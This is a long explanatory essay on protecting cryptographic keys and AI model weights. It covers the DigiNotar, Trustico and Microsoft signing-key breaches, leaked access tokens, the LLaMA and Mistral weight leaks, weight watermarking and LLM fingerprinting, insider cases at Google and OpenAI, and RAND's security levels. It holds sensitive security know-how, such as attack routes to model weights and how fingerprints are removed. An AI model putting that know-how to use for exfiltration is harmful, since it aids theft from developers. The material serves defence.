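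After a week of experiments, the intruder issued his first false certificate on 10 July. By midnight he had issued 283, for names including Google, Skype and the CIA.

One of DigiNotar's keys, used for certificates in retail card payments, probably escaped compromise. The intruder controlled its server too, but DigiNotar said that the key's smartcard had been in a vault throughout. Fox-IT felt able to clear only the authority that used this key. The smartcard was therefore a useful control as long as it stayed in the vault, although the evidence for this is DigiNotar's word. The company had no records of when staff had used the other cards. The HSMs deleted their logs whenever someone switched them off, and DigiNotar hadn't followed the manufacturer's advice to store the logs elsewhere.

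DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that compared issued certificates with the company's office records. It revoked the ones it could find. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

The intruder had deleted some of the records, including those of a certificate that covered Google's websites. In August, attackers used the certificate to pose as Google and intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Several people can share an address, so the number of victims is uncertain. On 28 August a Gmail user posted a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites, but users of other browsers got no warning.

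By then DigiNotar couldn't prove which of its certificates were genuine. Its logs were on servers the intruder had controlled, and he could have made false certificates that looked like old, legitimate ones. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and on 20 September a court declared it bankrupt.

### Why Trustico had its customers' keys

A website's owner should normally generate the site's key pair on the site's own server. Only the public key has to go to the certificate authority, so neither the authority nor a reseller needs to see the private key.

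Trustico, a certificate reseller, offered to generate customers' public and private keys on its website. One customer, who had bought thousands of certificates, said this had been the default. Trustico kept the private keys and told SearchSecurity, a trade publication, that it held them in "cold storage", which usually means offline, in case it had to revoke the certificates.

In February 2018 Trustico asked DigiCert, which had taken over Symantec's certificate business, to revoke about 50,000 certificates. DigiCert wanted either the website owners' permission or proof that someone had compromised the keys. According to DigiCert's account in *How do you handle mass revocation requests?* (Rowley, 2018), Trustico sent it a file of 23,000 private keys on 27 February. DigiCert (2018) puts the number at about 20,000 and says Trustico's chief executive emailed them.

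Industry rules required DigiCert to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that its key was compromised, and it had now received 23,000 such keys by email. It revoked those certificates the next day but did not revoke the other 27,000 or so. Trustico's system for automatically giving customers replacements failed.

Trustico's general manager, Zane Lucas, denied that anyone had compromised the keys or that Trustico had said so, but Rowley says Trustico had claimed a compromise. Lucas said that Trustico no longer trusted Symantec's management of its account and that Chrome was about to reject Symantec's certificates anyway. Sending the private keys to another company compromised them, whether or not Trustico had claimed an earlier compromise.

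Trustico's reason for storing the keys, that they might be needed to revoke certificates, is also weak. According to Rowley, DigiCert will revoke a certificate for anyone who proves control of the website's domain, so the owner doesn't need the private key. Böck, in *Trustico debacle shows risk of key generation by resellers*, treats key generation by resellers as the problem in itself. Customers who let a reseller make their keys can't tell how many copies it keeps. Offline storage may protect those copies from intruders, but Trustico could still retrieve 23,000 of them to get its way in a dispute with a supplier.

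### Microsoft's key from 2016

On 15 June 2023, security staff at the US State Department noticed unusual access to the department's e-mail through an alert they had written, called Big Yellow Taxi. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. It had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day.

The intruders belonged to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board found that they had entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals (*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, 2024). They read the e-mail of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

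In 2023, intruders signed their own access tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have been useless to them because it was past its retirement date and was meant for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, not government mail.

Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. Software replaced signing keys automatically in its business identity system, but staff replaced them by hand, and infrequently, in the older consumer system. After a major outage in 2021 that was linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It planned to automate the work later but hadn't done so, and it had no alerts for the keys' age. When the State Department raised the alarm, more than two years after the key's planned retirement, Microsoft's services were still accepting it.

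The key worked on government mail because of a software flaw. Customers had asked for one place where their programs could look up Microsoft's public keys, so Microsoft listed consumer and business keys together. It didn't adequately update its token-checking software to distinguish the two kinds of key, so the mail service accepted tokens for business accounts even if a consumer key had signed them. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the intruders could have opened essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's business e-mail service.

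Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so every further attempt to use it had to come from the intruders, and those attempts helped investigators trace them.

How the group got the key is still unclear. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider copying the key when it was created to a quantum computer breaking the encryption. In September 2023 it published what it called the most probable explanation. In that account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, including the key. Someone then moved the file to the company's ordinary network, where the intruders found it through an engineer's compromised account.

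Microsoft had never found a crash file containing the key, so this is not an established case of a stray copy. It realised soon after publication that its statement was wrong, told the inquiry so in November and corrected it publicly in March 2024. The group did break into the engineer's account in 2021, and Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's laptop before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer in 2020. But there is no direct evidence that this led to the theft of the key. Microsoft considers it unlikely that an insider was responsible.

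Because Microsoft doesn't know how the thieves got the key, it can't be sure that it has closed the route they used or that they took only one key. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping logs of access to a key for as long as the key is active and at least two years afterwards. For a key from 2016 that was still active in 2023, that would have meant about nine years of logs.

### Keys in code, notebooks and links

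Far more people handle access keys than signing keys, and they often leak them. A programmer may paste a key into code to test it, meaning to take it out later. If she uploads the code to GitHub before she does, deleting the key from the current version isn't enough, because GitHub also keeps earlier versions. AI researchers do much of their work in notebooks, which are documents that store code together with its results. Someone who prints a key to check that it loaded correctly may leave it in the saved results, even if the code never contains it.

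Links can contain secrets too. In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on GitHub for downloading some image-recognition models. The link included an access token with a list of permissions, an expiry date and a signature made with the storage account's key. The token gave access to all 38 terabytes in the account, not just the models. The account included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages.

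The token also let anyone change or delete files, so an attacker could have put malicious code into the models others were downloading. It was originally due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051. Wiz, a cloud security company, found the token in June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the token on 24 June, the same day it invalidated Storm-0558's key.

Anyone with a storage account's key can create such links on their own computer, and Microsoft's cloud keeps no list of them, so an administrator can't look up which links exist. Cancelling one generally means replacing the account's key, which breaks every other link made with the old key.

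In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had put an access key on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of them apparently built for Musk's other companies. The security company GitGuardian had sent the employee an automatic warning on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. A stranger could have used it to query unreleased models, though that isn't the same as copying their weights.

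The newest large count of such leaks is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). In 2025, the company's software searched 1.94 billion public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to code) for text that looks like a password, key or token. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) gives the total as about 28.65 million secrets, up 34% from 2024.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it benefits when such figures look alarming. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) says that leaks are growing faster than the software ecosystem. Leaked secrets have grown faster than the number of developers since 2021, but in 2025 they grew more slowly than public commits, which rose by 43%. The average commit therefore contained about 6% fewer secrets than the year before, though the rate was still about 15 secrets per thousand commits. The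 total also does not show how many of these secrets still worked or gave access to anything important.

Keys for AI services made up only 4% to 5% of the total, but their number rose by 81% to about 1.28 million. Commits written with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, according to GitGuardian. The assistant may not be the cause, since people may use it more often for new projects that need many keys, or its users may be less experienced. Comparing averages can't separate these explanations.

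### Finding leaks and shortening the life of keys

Secret scanners search code for text that matches the format of a known kind of key. GitHub can scan an upload before accepting it and block it if the scan finds a match. This takes little effort and prevents many careless mistakes. A scanner can miss a key in a format it doesn't recognise, and GitGuardian reports that keys from newer AI companies are much more likely to get past GitHub's check.

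A scanner also depends on someone responding correctly. Microsoft's own scanner had detected the link to the 38 terabytes, but the company wrongly marked the result as a false alarm. In the xAI case, the employee received a correct warning, but the key kept working for two months. If the scanner can report a key directly to the company that issued it, the company can cancel it without waiting for the programmer, though someone may already have used it.

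Short-lived credentials reduce the need for a prompt response to a leak. Instead of storing a permanent key, a program proves its identity to a cloud service and receives a token that works for, say, an hour. If the token turns up on GitHub the next day, it will have expired. But a thief who is already watching could copy more than four terabytes in that hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, and all 38 terabytes in about eight and a half hours.

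The service that issues these tokens needs a signing key that lasts longer than they do. Storm-0558 had such a key, so even if each forged token had expired after five minutes, the group could have signed another.

The maximum lifetime of website certificates is also falling. It was over a year until March 2026, when browser makers and certificate authorities reduced it to 200 days, and it is due to fall to 47 days in 2029. This will help when a website's key leaks and nobody notices. A 47-day limit would have done less against the DigiNotar intruder, because a certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired on about 26 August, only two days before the Gmail user's post.

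Automatic rotation limits how long a stolen signing key is useful, as short lifetimes do for tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board suggests replacing signing keys about once a month and monitoring the system that replaces them. Services that rely on a key must also stop accepting the old one. Microsoft's 2016 key was no longer supposed to sign new tokens, but the thieves could still use it because the mail service accepted the tokens they signed with it.

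If Microsoft had retired that key on schedule, the key would have been useless in 2023, however the group had obtained it. Rotation does little against someone who can take each new key, as Walker could. It can also cause outages, as it did at Microsoft in 2021. Automating rotation reduces the risk that someone will forget a step or put the job off indefinitely, but a faulty automatic change could lock out many customers at once.

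### Hardware, records and public logs

A hardware security module (HSM) would probably have made Microsoft's key harder to steal. The Cyber Safety Review Board accepts that ordinary HSMs can't always produce as many signatures as a large cloud company needs, and recommends that such companies at least keep keys in isolated systems that release them as little as possible. Neither measure would stop an intruder who controls an authorised server from requesting signatures, as happened at DigiNotar.

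Hardware can also protect tokens. Most tokens work for whoever presents them. A bound token also requires a key on the user's device, ideally in a chip that won't release it, and the device must use that key for each request or session. When Storm-0558 broke into Microsoft's network in 2021, it captured an engineer's token and reused it to pose as the engineer. A bound token would have been useless on another computer. However, an intruder who controls the engineer's own laptop can use the key in its chip to make requests as long as the laptop is on.

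Binding by itself wouldn't have stopped the forgeries of 2023 either, since someone who can sign tokens can bind them to their own key. It might have saved the investigators some time. British officials spent the first two days collecting victims' devices because they suspected the intruders had stolen tokens from those devices.

The direct defence against forgery is to record everything the issuer signs. Since an attack by Chinese hackers in 2009, Google has tried to give every token a unique number and store it in a database. When a token comes back, Google looks it up. A forged token has a valid signature but no entry in the database, so Google can reject it. But other companies' services may accept the same tokens without being able to check the database, and an intruder inside the issuing system could get it to create and record tokens for him.

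Amazon's cloud limits the damage in another way, by giving each customer separate keys for its users. Microsoft had used one key to sign for all its consumer accounts, and the flaw let that key sign for business accounts too.

DigiNotar discovered the attack by comparing its own record of certificates with what its servers had issued. But this check had not been working earlier, and nobody outside the company could repeat it. Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers proposed after the breach, makes the record public. A certificate authority submits each certificate to independent logs, which return signed promises to list it, usually within a day. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018. The entries are linked mathematically, so a log's operator can't remove one without leaving evidence.

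Domain owners can watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. If the logs had existed in 2011, Google could have learned of the false certificate by about 11 July, seven weeks before the Gmail user's post. If the intruder had kept the certificate out of the logs, browsers that required logging would have rejected it.

The logs don't prevent a certificate authority from signing a false certificate, and a thief can use one until somebody notices it and gets it revoked. Google watches the logs for certificates in its own names, but the owner of a small website may not know the logs exist. The logs also wouldn't reveal a theft of keys like those Trustico stored, because a thief with a website's private key can use the genuine certificate, which is already logged.

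## Weights that got out, and thefts that took something else, 2022 to 2026

A company that leaks a website's private key can get a new certificate the same day. Meta had no such remedy when somebody posted the weights of its LLaMA language models online in March 2023. RAND's study of weight security cites two leaks, this one and a less clear case involving an early model from the French company Mistral.

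### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models, and claimed that the second smallest beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most tests. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, which were not open to public download. Meta considered each application separately and gave successful applicants their own copy, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial research.

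The arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March a torrent link to the weights appeared on the message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download a file from one another without a central server. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth, so Meta could have learned of the leak without monitoring software. The four models have about 117 billion weights in total. At two bytes each, that is about 235 gigabytes, which takes about five hours to download on a 100-megabit line.

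A leak within a week is very quick. If Meta had approved a thousand people by then, each with the 0.1% yearly chance of leaking assumed in the earlier table, the chance of a leak in the first week would have been about 2%. For that chance to reach 50%, each person would have needed a yearly chance of about 3.6%. One leak isn't enough to establish the true rate, but a high rate wouldn't be surprising. Many AI researchers thought that weights should be public anyway, so a leaker could see the act as generous and do it without a bribe.

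Meta could still refuse new applicants and ask websites to remove copies. It sent copyright notices, including one to GitHub about a tool for downloading the weights, although the law is unsettled on whether copyright covers numbers that a machine has learned. Neither step affected the people who already had the file. Within days, programmers had the smaller models running on laptops. In July Meta stopped trying to control who had the weights and released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses.

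### Mistral, January 2024

On 28 January 2024, an account named Miqu Dev uploaded a model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The files were quantised, meaning each weight was stored in fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and slightly less accurate. At five bits per weight, 70 billion weights take up about 44 gigabytes.

Before Mistral commented on the leak, hobbyists had noticed that the model used Mistral's prompt format and that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the company offered only as an online service. Three days after the upload, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was his company's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mensch described it as an old model that the company had distributed "quite openly". Mistral had trained it from Llama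 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The terms of those customers' contracts aren't public.

Mensch's account is the only evidence for how the model got out, and he had some reason to make the loss sound small. But he admitted that a customer had been careless with his company's property when he could have said nothing. He left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and didn't demand that the site take the files down.

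Both developers had given complete copies to people outside the company and relied on a licence or contract to stop them from sharing the copies. AMI's "DO NOT TRUST" label had the same weakness. A licence may let the developer sue a leaker, but only if the developer can identify the leaker.

### Marking each partner's copy

Mensch said that the leaked version was watermarked, but not how the mark worked or whether it had led Mistral to the customer. In principle, a developer can give each partner a slightly different copy of a model and record who has which. Film studios tried the same technique, called traitor tracing, with discs.

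One method alters the weights themselves. For each partner, the developer draws a secret random pattern of plus and minus signs and nudges a million of the weights up or down to match, by too little to affect the model's answers. If a copy appears online, the developer subtracts the original weights from it and checks the differences against each partner's pattern:

score = (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ) ÷ (σ√n)

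Here *n* is the number of marked weights, each *s* is +1 or −1 from the partner's pattern, and each *d* is the difference found in that weight. σ is the typical size of any changes that someone has made to the weights since. An innocent partner's score will be close to 0 and very rarely above 4. The score for the partner whose copy leaked averages

√n × ε ÷ σ

where ε is the size of the nudge.

Suppose the leaker has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data), typically changing each weight by a hundred times the nudge. Nobody could find the mark in any single weight, but over a million weights the score is 1,000 × 1/100 = 10, which chance almost never produces.

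Partners can also work together and average their copies before leaking the result, which dilutes each one's mark.

| What the leakers did | Marked weights | Score of each leaker's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One leaker fine-tuned his copy | 1 million | 10 |
| Two averaged their copies, then fine-tuned | 1 million | 5 |
| Ten averaged their copies, then fine-tuned | 1 million | 1 |
| Ten averaged their copies, then fine-tuned | 100 million | 10 |

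A score of 5 is still strong evidence and would identify both leakers, but a score of 1 is worthless as evidence. Identifying ten colluders therefore takes a hundred times as many marked weights as identifying one leaker, but a model with hundreds of billions of weights has more than enough.

Quantising doesn't necessarily remove the mark either. If the nudge is a hundredth of the gap between two permitted values, 99 weights in 100 are rounded to the value they would have had anyway. The other 10,000 of the million end up one step away, each in the direction the pattern predicts. These sums assume that the leaker's changes are unrelated to the pattern and that he leaves the weights in order. He can rearrange a model's internal units without changing what it computes, and the developer then has to match them up before comparing the weights.

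That method requires the leaked file. If a thief runs the model on his own server and only lets people ask it questions, the developer needs a mark that shows up in the answers. The developer can train each partner's copy to give a particular odd reply to a secret question, then put the question to the suspect service. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to memorise 24,576 such pairs of questions and replies without making it noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. They chose replies that were unlikely but not absurd, to disturb the model as little as possible. The fingerprints persisted after fine-tuning on standard training data.

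A large supply of fingerprints is useful because fine-tuning may erase some pairs and each test reveals one secret question to whoever runs the server. Nasery and colleagues also argue that many fingerprints help identify users who combine their copies.

Ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test of a fingerprint because the person doing it isn't trying to remove it. Later in 2025, Nasery and another group of colleagues tested deliberate attacks in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* They assumed a host who knows that the model may carry a fingerprint and controls its inputs and outputs. Attacks designed for each method's weak point completely defeated ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful to customers. A fingerprint might well have caught the over-enthusiastic employee, but a state intelligence service would probably remove it.

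As with discs, even a fingerprint that survives identifies only the copy, not the person who leaked it. Fingerprints also do little to trace a leak from the developer's offices if everyone there works from the same file.

### Leaks and thefts

RAND counts one leak of a leading model, LLaMA, and arguably a second, Mistral's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment backed by more than 30 countries, found no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. These statements are compatible because RAND is counting leaks and the report is counting confirmed thefts.

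Weights have leaked once they reach people the developer didn't authorise, however they got there. Theft is narrower and means that someone took a copy they had no right to have, by breaking in or by abusing access they had for another purpose. On the known facts, LLaMA and the Mistral model were leaks but not thefts. In each case the developer had shared copies voluntarily, and a recipient, or someone with access to a recipient's copy, passed one on against the rules.

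The line between a leak and a theft isn't sharp. An employee who posts a customer's copy of a confidential model has abused his access, and a court might call that misappropriation. The distinction matters more for choosing controls. Stronger defences around Meta's own servers would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because the leaked copy was one Meta had sent out deliberately.

A smaller case from 2022 fits the word "theft" better. NovelAI, an American company that sells AI-generated stories and images, announced that an intruder had broken into its code repositories on 6 October. The announcement mentioned only software and source code, but the files that later circulated online included the weights of its image models. If "weight theft" covers every kind of model, this case is hard to exclude. However, the Safety Report is about general-purpose AI, and NovelAI's image generator was adapted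 from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download.

### How much the silence proves

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became known because the leakers wanted other people to have the models. A thief who wants an advantage over rivals would keep quiet, as the Soviet buyers of Walker's key lists did for 17 years. The developer may never notice the theft, or may prefer not to tell its investors. Microsoft learned in 2023 that somebody had its signing key only because a customer saw odd entries in a log, and a thief who runs stolen weights on his own computers leaves no entries in anyone else's log.

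It is possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose that before looking at the record you thought it equally likely that there had been one theft of a leading model or none. If thefts become public 80% of the time, the absence of any confirmed case should lower your estimate from 50% to about 17%:

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

If thefts become public only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 47%, and ten independent thefts would all stay hidden about 35% of the time.

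The 10% and the 80% are both invented, and nobody has a good way of measuring the true figure, which surely differs between kinds of theft. Hobbyists recognised the Mistral model within days from the way it answered, so a stolen leading model on open download would probably not go unrecognised for long. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore decent evidence that nobody has stolen a leading model and published it, but much weaker evidence that no government or competitor has stolen one and kept it private.

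### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Insiders have also taken things other than weights. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access through his job to confidential information about the data centres where Google trains its models. He uploaded this information to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The material described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom networking card.

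Reports of how much he took differ because prosecutors counted it in several ways. They cited about 500 files in the first indictment in March 2024, more than 1,000 files in a second in February 2025, and more than 2,000 pages at trial. The material would have helped a rival build the machines used to train a model, but it included no model weights, which would have given the rival a finished model.

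According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. This helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the PDFs no longer looked like the original files. The amount of data didn't help Google detect him either. If each of 2,000 pages took up 100 kilobytes, they would total 200 megabytes, or 0.02% of a terabyte.

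Prosecutors said that he was meanwhile in talks, from about June 2022, to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm* reports that the indictment put the pay at $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Prosecutors also said that in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google's offices so that he would appear to be at work.

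Google caught him late and partly by luck. According to the indictment, it noticed a separate upload he made from China in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Late that month, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google had no reason to search his network history until then. When it did, it found existing records of the earlier uploads, the first of which were 19 months old.

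In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. An FBI official quoted in The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. But on 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned all seven espionage convictions. In his order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023 that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had relied on Ding's application to a Chinese state programme for recruiting experts, but he applied in late 2023, months after those uploads.

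The trade-secret convictions stand for now. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months didn't reflect how serious the theft was. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, as Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports.

In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding, a former Google engineer (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

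### The recorder behind the television

The OpenAI case is at a much earlier stage. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who joined the company's product team in July 2025, faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. He has pleaded not guilty. The details of his conduct below are allegations by prosecutors and the company.

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. It was a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone and an encrypted memory card. The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near it about six times that month. He was not authorized to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera, which recorded him coming in and looking behind the television. The complaint, as described in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device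 found in OpenAI conference room*, also says he left a bag unattended in another room, containing his wallet, identification and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

Prosecutors asked a judge to keep him in jail. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, they said he had used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build and encrypt the recorder, and that his phone contained photographs of at least one other hidden recorder. They also described messages in which a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to join an AI project in the kingdom. He agreed, but not until his OpenAI shares had vested. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyer replied that he had every reason to stay because he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November.

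In November prosecutors said that his personal laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times report, gives the recording period as three weeks in September. Prosecutors date the recorder behind the television to about 28 September, two days before OpenAI found it. It could have captured only about 48 hours in that time, so if the date and the 160-hour total are both right, most of the recordings must come from an earlier device or visit. The defence describes him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive.

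The evidence of spying is weaker than the first headlines suggested. US officials spoke of national security, but the complaint doesn't allege espionage. In mid-November prosecutors told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer may have confidential files without having stolen them, so the second statement doesn't quite contradict the first, nor does it prove a theft. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes the judge as saying there was "no spy story" before the court at that point.

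OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied weights, source code or customer data. That assurance does not cover conversations in the room, where executives discussed unpublished research and technical progress. A recording could give somebody with stolen weights part of the model's architecture, and could reveal which employees have access to the weights. 160 hours of compressed speech might take up two or three gigabytes, which would fit on a memory card and never have to cross the company's network.

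By December prosecutors were asking a judge to return Alfozan to custody, citing his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

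## Limiting who can copy the weights inside a laboratory

Linwei Ding could copy Google's confidential files because his job required him to read them. John Walker could copy the Navy's key cards for the same reason. An AI laboratory can do more to stop insiders copying its weights, because people who train, test or study a model mostly need the results of calculations with the weights, not the file itself. RAND based much of its 2024 advice about insiders on this difference.

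### How RAND arrived at its levels

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked for leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security staff, security specialists from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at leading laboratories, and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers sorted attackers into five groups by the resources behind a single operation. The weakest is one person with several days and up to $1,000 to spend. The strongest is about 1,000 specialists with years to work and up to $1 billion. They also collected 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. For each vector, they asked the experts how likely each group was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Scores run from 1, a chance of up to 20%, to 5, a chance of more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points.

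The scores helped determine which controls belong at which security level. If a group scored above 1 for an attack vector, the level meant to stop that group has to include a defence against that vector.

The scores are rough because most of the experts each commented on a minority of the vectors, and the researchers looked for the centre of their opinions instead of calculating an average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but much less about bribery, suppliers and break-ins, so the scores are least certain for some of the routes that matter most to custody. The experts did generally agree that insiders are a serious risk.

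### Ways around the guarded copy

A laboratory that guards its main copy of the weights well may still lose them by another route. The table shows the experts' scores for four such routes.

| Route | Amateurs | Opportunists | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ordinary state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Alternative or emergency access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
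| Bribed or cooperative employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Access that executives approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Of the four routes, only stray copies give even amateurs a reasonable chance of success. The security team may not know that a forgotten backup or checkpoint exists. RAND's examples from other fields include an unencrypted USB stick that a Heathrow Airport employee dropped in the street in 2017. It contained the airport's patrol details and its plans for protecting the Queen.

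A thief can use exposed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to reach the main copy of the weights. RAND cites a survey in which 57% of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes and 62% shared them by text message or e-mail.

Emergency access is harder to remove because somebody usually has a good reason to need it. An administrator may have to repair a system at night, or a legal department may have to answer a court order. Several experts described "break glass" accounts that can reach every relevant encryption key. These accounts bypass most other defences, and some of the departments that hold them know little about security. An attacker can create an emergency by disrupting a vital service, then wait for staff to connect a debugging device to a machine they would normally keep isolated.

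Vendors may have access too, for example if they set up servers or manage a laboratory's cloud spending. Attackers broke into the network of the US Office of Personnel Management with a credential stolen from a subcontractor, and the breach affected tens of millions of security-clearance records.

A recruiter doesn't have to say who he works for, as Walker showed with Jerry Whitworth. According to RAND, a recruiter can choose a story to suit the employee, posing as a campaigner for openness to someone who thinks the company is too secretive, or as an opponent of rapid AI progress to someone who wants it to slow down.

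Executives can also approve the access themselves, perhaps secretly and for money, or an investor may press the company into a partnership that gives an outsider legitimate access. Such access would look normal in the logs. At SL4 and above, the laboratory vets its investors and tells employees how to report a senior official to an outside body such as the FBI.

### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

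| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions to custody |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees can open the weights, and a log records who did |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunists | Weights stay on servers and never on laptops; staff block stray copies or search for them |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies; nobody reads them directly; ceilings on the number of people with access |
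| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Separate protected machines; hardware limits on all output; no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; nobody works alone; nobody can recover a lost key |

Custody changes most between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights, and the design relies on the team being honest. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

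SL3 requires multiparty authorisation for changes to security-related code, meaning that at least two people must approve each change. An intruder who controls two employees' laptops could satisfy this rule overnight by using one account to propose a change and the other to approve it. SL4 therefore adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to see the change and stop it. Even two people together need further approval to enter the protected area, which would have made spying harder for Walker, who repeatedly recruited colleagues.

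SL4 also includes confidential computing, which keeps the weights in protected memory while the model runs.

SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each layer has to hold even if all the others fail. SL5 also allows no emergency recovery of the keys that protect the weights, so a laboratory that loses a key permanently loses whatever it protected, just as a lost key left cryptographers unable to count the votes in their own election.

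In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. For everyday use at that level, it proposed a new kind of hardware security module (HSM) that would hold the entire model and release only its answers and the results of limited fine-tuning. RAND knew of nobody who had built one. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

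### Keeping track of copies

Under SL3, the laboratory keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one for training, one for research and one for the public service. Employees can't make another copy for their own convenience. The machines that store the weights, or the keys to them, don't run less secure applications.

Sometimes the laboratory needs another full copy of the weights, for instance to open a new data centre. Several people, including an executive such as the head of information security, have to approve each request, and their approval covers a fixed number of copies. Every copy has to stay inside the same access controls, and the laboratory records each one.

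A register of approved copies has the same weakness as the Navy's inventories, because it lists only the copies that somebody reported. Searching the network, as SL2 requires where copying isn't blocked, can find some of the others. But a search for exact duplicates would miss a compressed version, because its size and contents are different. SL3 prevents staff from reading the file, which keeps them from copying it in the first place.

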